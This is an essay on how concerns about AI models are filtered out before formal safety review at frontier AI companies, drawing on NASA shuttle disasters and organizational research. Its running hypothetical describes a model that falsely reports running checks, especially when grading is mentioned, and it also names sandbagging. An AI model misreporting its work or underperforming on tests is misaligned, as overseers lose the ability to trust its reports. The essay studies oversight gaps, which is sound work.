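# What reaches formal safety review inside AI companies, and what is decided before it

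## How a risk gets from a team to a safety review

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for, what safeguards it will add if it finds them, and how it decides whether to release a model. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper scored the policies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%.

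These policies lead up to a formal review, which is an assessment with a written mandate, named reviewers and a recorded outcome. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group does this review under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its models. The group is made up of OpenAI leaders, who read the test evidence and advise top management.

Reviewers can consider only what other people send them. By the time a model comes up for review, testers, engineers and managers have already decided whether an odd result was a risk or a bug, whether the framework applied to it, how to word it in a summary, and whether to tell anyone senior. Each of these choices is screening, which means any decision, written or unwritten, that settles whether a matter goes on to formal review. A screened-out case is a matter that someone settles earlier, so it never reaches the reviewers.

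### Who works where

Research teams design and train the models. Product teams turn them into applications and manage the launch schedule, while legal and policy staff work out what regulators require of the company and what its customers may do. Several groups usually share the safety work. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities, research teams that work on safety and alignment (getting models to do what people intend), and platform safety teams that monitor how customers use released models and report what they learn to the other teams.

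Officers with specific duties sit above the teams. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, lists a head of safety systems, a head of preparedness, a chief information security officer, a chief compliance officer and a general counsel. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer share the final judgment on risk. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves new models, while applications built on those models go through separate expert reviews and forums. Boards of directors mostly oversee management's decisions. At OpenAI and Anthropic, directors normally learn of decisions after management has made them, and OpenAI's board can reverse them.

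Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks tend to leave unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. They acknowledge that they were grading documents, and a company's actual process may be stricter or looser than the one it has written down.

### What the reviewers receive and produce

The Safety Advisory Group works from two documents. The Capabilities Report contains the results of automated tests that OpenAI runs on every covered system, meaning any model or product within the scope its framework sets. The tests indicate whether the model may have reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for extra safeguards. The Safeguards Report lists the ways a release could lead to severe harm and the protection against each. It also includes the evidence that the protections work, an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable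 limits of the information.

On capabilities, the group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, or find that it has not and recommend nothing further. It can also ask for a "deep dive", slower work such as expert testing or laboratory studies. On safeguards, it can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger protection. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports, the group's decision and its reasoning.

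At Anthropic, in-house experts write a Risk Report every three to six months on all the company's models in public use and some that only staff use. Colleagues comment on it, and both the report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. For each release, Anthropic also publishes a system card, which is a developer's account of a model's testing and risks. It adds a separate risk analysis when the new model is significantly more capable than any it has analyzed before.

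### One concern in five steps

In a hypothetical case, a tester at an AI company is reading transcripts of a new model doing programming tasks a week before launch. In a handful of them, the model reports having run a check that it never ran. This seems to happen more often when the task mentions grading. The tester has no score to support this, only an impression that the model behaves oddly and that the previous one did not. If the impression is right, the behavior is misalignment, meaning conduct that departs from what the model's developers or users intended.

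Somebody first has to notice the risk. That depends on how observant the tester is, but also on who chose the test tasks and who decided that a person should read the transcripts as well as the totals. Companies commit to much less of this open-ended searching than to testing for known dangers. Stelling and colleagues gave most of the twelve companies close to zero for commitments to find previously unknown risks. Some companies do it anyway. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team, which attacks the company's models in unstructured ways to find what standard tests miss, completed over 350 exercises in 2025. If the tester skims past the strange transcripts, they stay on a server with thousands of others and no one records a concern.

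Next, the tester, perhaps with a team lead, decides whether the concern is worth escalating, which means passing it to someone with more authority. A colleague might remember the previous model doing something similar and blame badly written prompts, and that explanation may well be right. The decision is recorded in a chat message at most.

Formal reporting channels are a poor fit for a tester who notices a model behaving oddly. OpenAI and Anthropic both invite staff to report possible violations of their frameworks. Anthropic undertakes to investigate and document each report and to update its board every quarter on all of them, substantiated or not, and it has since opened a route for informal inquiries about possible violations (Anthropic, 2026). But a model behaving oddly is not a violation. OpenAI's incident process fits better, since OpenAI expects to learn of potential safety incidents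 partly through employee reports. The tester would first have to think of a few strange transcripts as an incident, and the staff who run the process would then triage the report, sorting it by seriousness to decide who, if anyone, handles it.

If the tester does tell the safety lead, the lead has to decide whether the concern is in scope. Scoping means deciding which models, changes, uses or harms a review covers, and the decision can go against the tester in two ways.

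A formal safety review can miss a risk because it doesn't cover the model or the type of harm. When Google updates an existing model, staff first run a lighter check on whether its abilities have grown enough to require the full assessment. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), that check considers factors such as the model's origin, size and benchmark scores. A model can start to misreport its own work without any of these changing. Even when a model is covered, the review may not test for the harm in question. For each covered release, OpenAI measures biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, and a habit of reporting checks the model never ran doesn't clearly fall under any of these.

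When it is unclear whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group decides, but only if someone lower down notices the ambiguity and raises it, which a lead who feels sure of the answer has no reason to do. The record is patchy here too. In its framework, OpenAI promises to document reports made to the group and the group's own decisions, but not scoping decisions that a team makes by itself, so those may be recorded in a form or a ticket, or not at all.

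If the lead decides the concern should go forward, someone must summarize the transcripts in a few lines. OpenAI's Capabilities Report has room for such a summary because it includes test results and "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results". Whoever writes the report decides what is noteworthy. The first version of the framework made OpenAI's Preparedness team responsible for reporting to the Safety Advisory Group, but version 2 doesn't say who writes the Capabilities Report. The writer might accurately summarize the tester's finding as "occasional inconsistent self-reporting, not reproduced". The finished report stays on file, but anything the writer cut from the draft may not.

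Summaries can include unwelcome news. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Its internal Capability Report had disclosed the gap. Anthropic now also sends colleagues' comments up with the Risk Report, so a tester who dislikes the report's wording can object in those comments, provided the drafters ask the tester for them.

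The last step is to present the finding to the reviewers in a form they will consider. When every automated score is under its threshold and the launch date is close, reviewers can pass over one hedged line deep in a long report. If one of them does raise it, the group can ask for more work. The report, the decision and the reasons are all on file at this stage, so records are most complete where the fewest concerns remain. Anyone who later works only from the reviewers' files will mainly see the concerns that got through.

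### How the losses add up

Suppose that each of the five steps passes on 80% of the serious concerns that reach it. The figure is an illustration and comes from no company's data. Of 100 serious concerns, testers notice 80 and raise 64. Leads rule 51 of those in scope, 41 survive into the summary, and the reviewers consider 33:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

About two thirds of serious concerns are lost in this chain, even though each of the five steps passes on 80% of those it receives and nobody has done anything scandalous. If each step passed on 90%, about 59 of every 100 concerns would reach safety review. For 90 to reach it, each step would have to pass on about 98%.

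The figure of 33 assumes that a concern's fate at one step has no bearing on its fate at the next. Real steps are not independent, and this greatly affects the total. Suppose the people at every step saw all 100 concerns and would stop 20 of them. If they would all stop the same 20, such as vague ones with no score attached, 80 would reach the safety review. If the people at each step would stop a different 20, none would.

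Strict scoping also discourages escalation, because a tester may not mention a third concern after the lead has ruled the first two out of scope. But a concern can reach reviewers by more than one route. If two testers find the same problem and each has an independent 33% chance of getting it to the reviewers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 55%.

### Why companies screen at all

A sizable organization can't realistically send everything to its reviewers. One Google team ran 350 exercises in a year, and each exercise can turn up many odd outputs. Releases are also coming faster. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it could now improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its testing had to keep up, so it uses automated tests and checks them with expert studies. Most strange transcripts have ordinary explanations,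 and the people who work most closely with the model can usually recognize them. Senior leaders who had to read every transcript would read most of them badly, so a company that wants to miss fewer cases has to spend more of its reviewers' time.

### Four outcomes

When a serious concern fails to change a decision, it has ended in one of four ways.

| Outcome | In the tester's case | Who settled it | Usual trace |
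|---|---|---|---|
| Never noticed | Nobody reads the transcripts, or the reader sees nothing wrong | Whoever chose the tests and assigned the readers | Raw data |
| Noticed but not escalated | The tester puts it down to bad prompts and moves on | The tester or the team | A chat message, or memory |
| Escalated but ruled out of scope or below a threshold | The lead answers that the framework does not cover it, or that the scores are too low to matter | The lead, or whoever does triage | Sometimes a form or ticket |
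| Reviewed and accepted | The reviewers discuss it and the release goes ahead | Reviewers and management | Report, decision and reasons |

Only the first three are screening. Accepting a risk after review is not, because the risk reached the reviewers, though accepting it may be a mistake, even a terrible one. "Never noticed" counts as screening because somebody chose where to look, though they may not have thought of that as a decision about risk.

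If the writer of a summary leaves out a concern, it counts as noticed but not escalated, because people knew of it but nobody ruled on it and the reviewers did not receive it. If a team judges a concern to be below a threshold and sends nothing on, that counts as screening, but if the reviewers reach the same judgment after reading the evidence, it counts as review and acceptance.

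## What research on organizations says about lost warnings

Sociologists and management scholars were studying how organizations lose warnings long before AI companies existed. Much of their material comes from accidents, since an official inquiry can make people hand over memos and explain themselves. The accident they know best is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA held a formal review before every flight, and its reviewers had repeatedly discussed the part that failed.

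That part was an O-ring, a rubber seal between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. A presidential commission found that NASA had known for years that hot gas was damaging the O-rings, and that managers had launched on a cold morning over the objections of engineers. It also reported that managers had broken NASA's rules by keeping the dispute from their superiors. To the press and much of the public, the managers seemed to have knowingly risked seven lives.

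The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose to study the Challenger accident as a case of organizational misconduct. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that, thirteen months into the work, she checked the three most controversial rule violations against NASA's requirements and found that the rules allowed all three. She threw out her hypothesis and rebuilt the history of decisions about the boosters, using some 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, she concluded that the accident came from mistake, not misconduct, and that the people involved had largely done what NASA expected of them.

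### How O-ring damage became acceptable

The booster's designers had not expected the O-rings to erode, but erosion appeared on the second shuttle flight. Engineers studied the damage and decided that the joint could tolerate it, and NASA kept flying.

That first decision was the turning point, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The board reviewed the Challenger record while investigating the loss of a second shuttle. Once engineers had accepted some erosion, they took the next eroded ring as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. When a shuttle came home with worse damage, they added it to the experience they used to judge the next flight. The board compared this body of experience to an elastic waistband because it stretched to include worse damage.

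In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the evidence was confusing at the time. A flight with little or no damage often followed a bad one, so engineers believed their latest fix had worked. Some incidents happened in conditions so unusual that nobody expected them again, while others happened so often that they began to look like normal operation. Vaughan calls the result normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a repeated warning sign as acceptable. The people inside had stopped seeing it as deviance years before the accident made it look that way to outsiders.

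A shuttle launch in January 1985 might have broken the pattern. The shuttle had stood on the pad through three nights of unprecedented cold, and after the flight engineers found that a joint had nearly failed. Hot gas had eroded one O-ring and reached its backup, blackening the putty in between. The engineers realized they needed to test how cold affected the rings, but the tests were given low priority because the backup ring was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida.

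NASA also downgraded the joint's official classification from Criticality 1, the top category on its list of critical parts, to 1-R, for a part with a backup. In the month before Challenger flew, staff marked the problem as closed in the tracking system.

### The night before the launch

The forecast for January 28 was colder than anything in the engineers' experience. Engineers in Utah at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, wanted to delay and advised against launching below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. At 8:45 p.m. Eastern time on the evening before the launch, 34 people joined a teleconference from Utah, NASA's Kennedy Space Center and its Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster project.

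The engineers had a chart linking cold to O-ring damage, but their argument was qualitative. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later said he had no data to quantify the danger and knew only that it was "away from goodness". Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected to their proposed temperature limit: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. A senior vice president told them, "Take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat." Only the managers voted. When the call resumed, they withdrew the recommendation to delay. A Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add, but no one spoke, and the call ended at 11:15.

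Engineers who still objected testified afterwards that management's authority had intimidated them, that they were used to handing over their analysis and letting managers decide, and that they lacked the figures to argue further. Others on the call had useful information but kept quiet from the start, because they didn't specialize in O-rings or hadn't worked on them recently. No safety staff took part, because nobody had thought to call them.

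NASA normally asked engineers to prove that a flight was safe, but that night they had to prove that it was unsafe. The data they needed did not exist because NASA had classified the problem as minor for years and had never paid for the tests. A low rating can persist in this way because managers use it to decide which problems get time and money for further study, and without that study nobody finds a reason to raise the rating.

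### How a formal review can pass a bad decision

NASA grounded shuttles when it saw a plain danger, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. But when a problem was ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to be tolerating it, the schedule and budget left no room for a thorough study. Vaughan calls this the culture of production. By the 1980s, people at NASA saw meeting deadlines and controlling costs as part of doing the job well, partly because Congress and the White House had approved an ambitious program and then held down its budget. Following procedures also reassured them, because they believed that anyone who had obeyed every rule had done everything possible for safety.

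Vaughan also had to explain why senior officials at the agency did not step in. They knew about the O-rings but not how serious the problem was, so the usual explanation, that someone hid the bad news, doesn't fit. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organization is built can keep the seriousness of a problem from the people who oversee it, even if no one is concealing anything.

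NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four levels. It was adversarial and open to all, which is more than AI companies promise in their published frameworks. But at every level the reviewers relied on the project engineers' analysis. Each level passed its conclusions to the one above, and the presentations got shorter along the way. NASA's internal safety office could not run its own tests, and the agency it was supposed to check controlled its budget. An outside safety panel was independent but visited infrequently.

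Reviewers repeatedly considered O-ring erosion before flights and accepted it, so it was not a screened-out case by the definitions used here. But someone at a lower level had already decided how dangerous it was, and the reviewers had no independent way to reopen that judgment. Counting the concerns that reach a formal review can therefore make the review look more effective than it is.

### What disappears from a summary

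James March and Herbert Simon described part of this mechanism in *Organizations*, a 1958 book on how people in large institutions make decisions, and called it uncertainty absorption. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The person who receives it can't check the reasoning and has to decide how far to trust the sender. After a few more rounds of this, people can end up treating a tentative guess as fact, even if nobody has lied. No large organization could function without uncertainty absorption, but it gives a good deal of power to whoever writes the summary.

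The last flight of the shuttle Columbia, in 2003, shows how a warning can be lost as it is passed up to managers. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team tried to estimate the damage with a computer model called Crater, but the impact was 400 times outside the model's validated limits. They reported that their analysis was incomplete and uncertain. The manager who heard their presentation thought the analysis was rigorous and summarized it in an informal spoken briefing to the Mission Management Team, which was running the flight. The summary did not include the uncertainties. The damaged wing failed as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died.

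Whoever cut the hypothetical tester's transcripts down to one line was absorbing uncertainty in the same way.

### Questions that never come up for decision

To get better evidence, the Debris Assessment Team asked for images of the wing in orbit, which the Defense Department could have tried to take. Managers required the team to show a "mandatory need" for the images without explaining how, although the images were the only way to show it. The managers also called off a separate request from engineers at Kennedy, and apologized to the Defense Department because the engineers had not used "proper channels". The board, in a text that Spaceflight Now published, counted three separate requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

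In the early 1960s the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that scholars of power had studied only decisions. People also use power to confine decisions to "safe" issues, so that awkward questions never come to a vote. Bachrach and Baratz called this nondecision-making. In one of their examples, a professor resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but says nothing there, so the minutes would not record any dispute. He may fear seeming disloyal, expect to be alone in his view, or think a committee would shelve his proposal.

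*Nondecision Making* uses the term "mobilization of bias" for the way beliefs and procedures can exclude issues even when no individual intends it. Geoffrey Debnam objected in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to separate this from covert control, and that their approach did not help empirical research. The objection matters for anyone investigating a company. An issue may be missing from a review board's minutes because someone blocked it, because the form had no box for it, or because people thought it unimportant. The last explanation mostly fits the Columbia managers, who believed that foam was a maintenance problem and so saw little reason to ask for photographs.

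### Warnings that build up for years

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, was more interested in the years before a disaster than in the final meeting. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared the public inquiries into three disasters. He found institutions with rigid beliefs, officials who neglected complaints from outsiders, and what he called decoys, problems that drew attention away from the real danger.

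One of the three was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. Local people had complained about the waste above the school, but they came to focus on the tipping of wet, fine-grained waste. When they won an agreement to stop it, they thought the matter was closed. The agreement addressed a slightly different problem, and the heap remained.

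Turner later extended the work to 85 accidents and disasters, and found that each had a long incubation period in which people ignored or misread the signs of danger. He called these cases "failures of foresight". Unlike in normalization of deviance, the signs need not repeat. They can be scattered among a local council, a contractor and two departments that rarely talk, so that no one person has enough of them to be alarmed. Choo (2008) adds in *Organizational Disasters* that people may filter out a warning or fail to recognize it as one. A reporting line can help with the filtering, but not when people don't realize there is anything to report.

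### Why people keep quiet

Most of these mechanisms affect people who believe that all is well, but some people know that something is wrong and say nothing. *Sounds of Silence*, by Morrison and Milliken, explains how whole workforces can fall silent when managers fear criticism from below and assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers ask for little feedback and react badly to the feedback they get. Employees talk to one another about this and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

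Employees may overestimate the risk of speaking up. If someone criticizes a plan and then misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two events even if they are unrelated. The story spreads, and managers can't easily correct it because nobody tells them about it. They may take the silence for agreement.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. All were part-time MBA students at one university. Thirty-four of them (85%) said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Only 51% said they were generally comfortable speaking up in their current job.

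The researchers sorted the reasons into categories, and most people gave more than one.

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 employees |
|---|---|
| Lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Hierarchy or an unsupportive culture | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
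| Worry about harming someone else | 20% |
| Poor relationship with a supervisor | 20% |

Fear of punishment is well down the list of reasons for keeping quiet. A rule against retaliation can protect a tester's job, but the tester may be more worried that the product team will stop inviting them to meetings. Such a rule also does little for someone who thinks that speaking up won't change anything. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it, so several people in an office can know about a problem that their director has never heard of.

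The 85% figure is the share of interviewees who had ever kept quiet, so it doesn't show what share of concerns go unreported. The interviewees were fairly young and were recalling past events. They had also volunteered for a study they knew was about speaking to superiors, which may have attracted people with a story to tell. Many of their concerns, such as pay and lazy colleagues, had little to do with technical danger. Some of those with mixed feelings said they could raise problems with a particular task but not with the organization as a whole. A tester might therefore find it easy to report a strange transcript but much harder to say that the launch schedule leaves no time to read transcripts.

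Later work supports part of the explanation. In one laboratory experiment and two surveys, Morrison and two colleagues found that feeling powerless is a key factor in why employees stay silent, and that it matters less when supervisors are open to hearing from them, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*.

### Had NASA learned?

After 1986, NASA had a better chance to fix its reporting than almost any other organization has had. It re-examined its list of critical parts and began recording every anomaly so that staff could follow trends. Engineers, who had attended only the lower levels of the readiness review, could now take part in all of it. Astronauts joined management and signed the final approval to launch.

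The presidential commission had also called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff across the agency. NASA created the office, but each space center kept a separate safety organization under the center's director, funded by the activities it was supposed to oversee. Then budgets shrank, NASA cut safety staff again, and the International Space Station brought back a tight schedule.

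The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the loss of Columbia largely repeated the pattern of Challenger. Foam had come off the tank on at least 65 of the 79 missions for which the board had usable images. NASA's designers had never meant the shuttle to withstand this, but staff had come to treat the damage as routine repair work. They classed it as "in-family", a label for problems within their previous experience. NASA had introduced the label after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would receive more attention, and familiar ones received less as a result. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit and damaged part of a booster. Managers gave the incident a lower status than earlier ones of its kind, then let the deadline for dealing with it slip until after Columbia's flight.

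Before the Challenger accident, engineers worried about the O-rings had written many memos. The Columbia board found no similar record for foam, probably because staff had regarded it as a maintenance matter from the beginning. Anyone who searched the files for dissent before 2003 would have found little and might have felt reassured. Safety officers were absent from the Challenger call, but they attended the Columbia meetings, where they listened and agreed.

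The board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organizational causes of the Challenger accident. It made 29 recommendations. Graham Warwick reported that the board had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone could keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

This is good evidence about NASA but weaker evidence for Vaughan's theory, because the test was not independent. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan describes how the board called her to testify and then invited her to join its work. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) credits her with writing most of the chapter that compares the two accidents. The downgraded labels and cancelled requests are documented regardless of who wrote about them, but the claim that the same forces produced both accidents depends more on her interpretation.

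She also acknowledges that an accident inquiry leaves out the accidents that were prevented. The shuttle flew 87 missions between the two disasters, and the reforms may have prevented other accidents.

### Organizations that hear bad news, and the problem of hindsight

Some workplaces seem to be good at catching warnings. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. The researchers called them high-reliability organizations. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld later described habits these organizations share. Their staff treat a small failure as a clue to a larger one and distrust simple explanations. In a crisis, whoever knows most makes the decisions, whatever their rank.

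In one of their stories, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found it. The next day the seaman received a formal commendation. News spreads through a ship as it does through an office, so everyone aboard learned that he had been commended after admitting a mistake.

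If these researchers are right, warnings are lost through bad management, and a well-run hierarchy can avoid losing them. Scott Sagan doubted this. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he studied the American nuclear weapons command, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation and looked like an excellent example of high reliability. He found a history of close calls that the organizations involved had often failed to learn from. When disasters are rare, an excellent record can be due to luck as well as good habits.

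Disaster research has the opposite weakness, because its famous cases, from Challenger to the Boeing 737 MAX, all ended badly, and an investigator who already knows the outcome can nearly always find a warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company launches 1,000 products and 10 end in disaster. Staff dismissed a warning before 9 of those 10, but also before 495 of the 990 launches that went well. Of the 504 launches with a dismissed warning, 9 ended badly, or about 1.8%. That is higher than the 1% rate for all launches, but it would hardly have persuaded anyone to cancel one. The space shuttle's foam record is similar, since nearly every shuttle that shed foam returned safely.

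Writers on Challenger also share much of their evidence. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall center, contains the complaint that journalists and academics relied on the presidential commission's material and mostly added analysis to confirm its story of bad communication. Books that agree with each other may therefore all rest on that one inquiry.

Vaughan's method addresses some of this. She followed the booster decisions forward from 1977 and asked what people knew at each point. She expected to find misconduct in the archive but reached a different explanation, which suggests that she was willing to let the evidence change her mind. She also noted that NASA grounded shuttles for other faults, so she could make some comparison between warnings it acted on and warnings it didn't. But she had no second space agency to study that faced the same budget pressure, used the same kind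 of review, and caught its O-ring problem in time. She acknowledges that researchers know much less about organizations that begin a similar decline and reverse it.

### What to look for in an organization with a formal review

These ideas are useful for studying AI companies only if evidence could count against them. Each implies something an investigator could check with access to the files and the staff.

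| Idea | What one would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | After each harmless incident, staff lower the severity label or relax the limit, and cite the earlier acceptance as the reason | Repeated anomalies lead to stricter labels or a halt |
| Culture of production | Clear dangers delay a launch, while ambiguous ones wait until after it | Teams often delay launches to study ambiguous problems |
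| Structural secrecy | Reviewers depend on the launching team's analysis and rarely overturn it | Reviewers order their own tests and sometimes reach a different answer |
| Uncertainty absorption | Caveats in the working notes are missing from the final summary | The caveats survive, or reviewers read the notes |
| Agenda control | Staff discuss some kinds of risk often, but review minutes never mention them | Awkward topics appear in the minutes as well |
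| Incubation | Before a failure, several teams or outsiders each held part of the warning | Failures come with no earlier signs, or with signs that one team had already put together |
| Organizational silence | Several people know of a problem and none has reported it, especially junior staff | Staff at all levels report problems, including ones that embarrass their managers |
| High reliability | People report many small problems and false alarms, and managers thank them | Serious incidents are as common where people report freely as where they don't |

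A company with few internal reports may have few problems, or its staff may be afraid to report them, so the count alone is weak evidence of either. Amy Edmondson found that better-led hospital teams could have more reported errors. A missing warning can also have several causes. If a caveat disappears between a tester's notes and the final report, the writer may have been saving space, the tester may have asked to drop it for fear of looking difficult, or a manager may have struck it out. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to read the drafts and talk to the people who wrote them.

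NASA flew the same basic machine again and again, so its engineers had a long run of results to grow comfortable with. AI developers replace their models within months, so a warning sign may not last long enough for anyone to get used to it. Still, a tester who is told that the previous model did the same thing is hearing the argument that was made about the O-rings. The signals also differ, because NASA could inspect a booster after each flight and measure the erosion, while a model that misreports its work may leave nothing so easy to measure.

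Theory can't settle which of these differences matters more, and none of the studies gives a rate that could be applied to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Even at NASA, Vaughan drew the wrong explanation from a presidential commission's published findings until she checked the alleged violations against the agency's rules. An outsider who has only a company's published framework has less evidence than Vaughan had when she started.

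## What the published frameworks require to be reviewed

Outsiders can learn from a published safety framework which models a company has promised to review and which harms it will look for, then compare those promises with what the company releases. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deserves the closest reading because OpenAI describes in some detail which conditions bring a model into review, and the events of 2026 tested several of those conditions.

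### OpenAI's test for what it reviews

Section 3.2 of the framework contains the main rule. It covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks that come with that threshold. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company, such as its earlier o1 and o3 models
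- any agentic system (one that uses tools to carry out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier of what AI can do, including significant ones that only staff use
- any significant change in the conditions under which people use an existing model, such as a major new feature or the option to fine-tune it (train it further for a purpose), if the change means that the existing reports no longer reasonably apply
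- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) that turn out to be unexpectedly and significantly more capable

A footnote narrows the last of these. If OpenAI has already found a model to be below the High threshold, versions that it distills, fine-tunes or compresses from that model will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Someone therefore has to identify such a reason before a derived model gets additional measures.

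OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High, the lower one, when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards while it is still in development. OpenAI can also start the process on a partly trained model if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

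### Which harms are on the list

Even a covered model is tested for only a few dangers. OpenAI tracks a type of capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, and the company must be able to measure it with tests. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It must be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

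Three categories currently meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The first version of the framework also included persuasion, but OpenAI removed it in version 2 because it did not meet the criteria. The company now deals with persuasion through usage rules, investigations of misuse, and support for standards and legislation. A reasonable argument for this is that political manipulation tends to work slowly and through many channels, so a laboratory test of one model would capture little of it. But testers who find a new model unusually persuasive no longer have a threshold to compare it with.

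OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, of areas it studies but does not promise to test at every release. The list includes sandbagging (doing worse on a safety test than in real use) and undermining safeguards, which covers deception. The closest match for what the tester saw, a model reporting checks it had never run, is probably on this list. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews of this research, so it can learn about the subject, but it may not see the strange transcripts from one model a week before launch.

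Requiring risks to be measurable makes sense for a company that wants firm thresholds. It also resembles what happened with NASA's O-rings, where the tests that would have revealed the danger had low priority because the danger was rated low. OpenAI has at least committed to developing tests for its Research Categories.

### Who rules on doubtful cases

The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. Under Appendix B, the group reviews reports, advises management on each release, oversees the framework as a whole, and recommends longer-term investments in safety. The appendix does not require teams to bring doubtful cases to the group.

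The appendix also limits the group's power over the cases it receives. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair, and can make decisions without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The group can fast-track an urgent report, but someone has to request that too. An employee who disagrees with a team's scoping decision can bypass the team through the company's reporting channel, but only if they hear about the decision.

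### A feature update, clause by clause

Suppose a company following OpenAI's rules reviews a coding model in March and finds it below the High threshold in every category. In September, the product team connects the model to a tool that runs commands on remote servers and lets it work for twelve hours at a time instead of one. The model itself has not changed, and the team calls this a feature update.

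Someone has to answer six questions to determine whether a case should go to the Safety Advisory Group, and each answer depends on that person's judgment.

1. Is it a new or updated deployment? Probably, though a team that is used to thinking about models may feel that nothing has been updated.
2. Does it have a plausible chance of reaching a threshold? One way to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity is to automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. A model that could not do this in an hour might manage it in twelve. Nobody has tested the new arrangement, and OpenAI attaches no percentage to "plausible".
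3. Is the new feature significant? The product team knows the feature best and also wants to ship it.
4. Do the March reports still reasonably apply? OpenAI's testers are supposed to use the best tools available, so the team can argue that they have already seen what the model can do with help. That may be true. But OpenAI itself treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's ability.
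5. If it counts as an incremental update, has capability risen unexpectedly and significantly? The team would have to measure to find out. It could also point out that it had fully expected a model with more time to get more done.
6. Is any of this ambiguous enough to take to the Safety Advisory Group? A team that has confidently answered the first five questions has no ambiguity left to report.

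On a plain reading, the update should probably go to the group, since OpenAI gives "significant new features" as an example of what is covered. But only tests would give real evidence on the second and fifth questions, and OpenAI is not guaranteed to run them until someone has decided that the update is covered.

Running time is a realistic concern. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a few of its staff used a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited use. This was a new model, so it is not an exact parallel, but a team could not have used the older tests to predict what would happen in a longer run.

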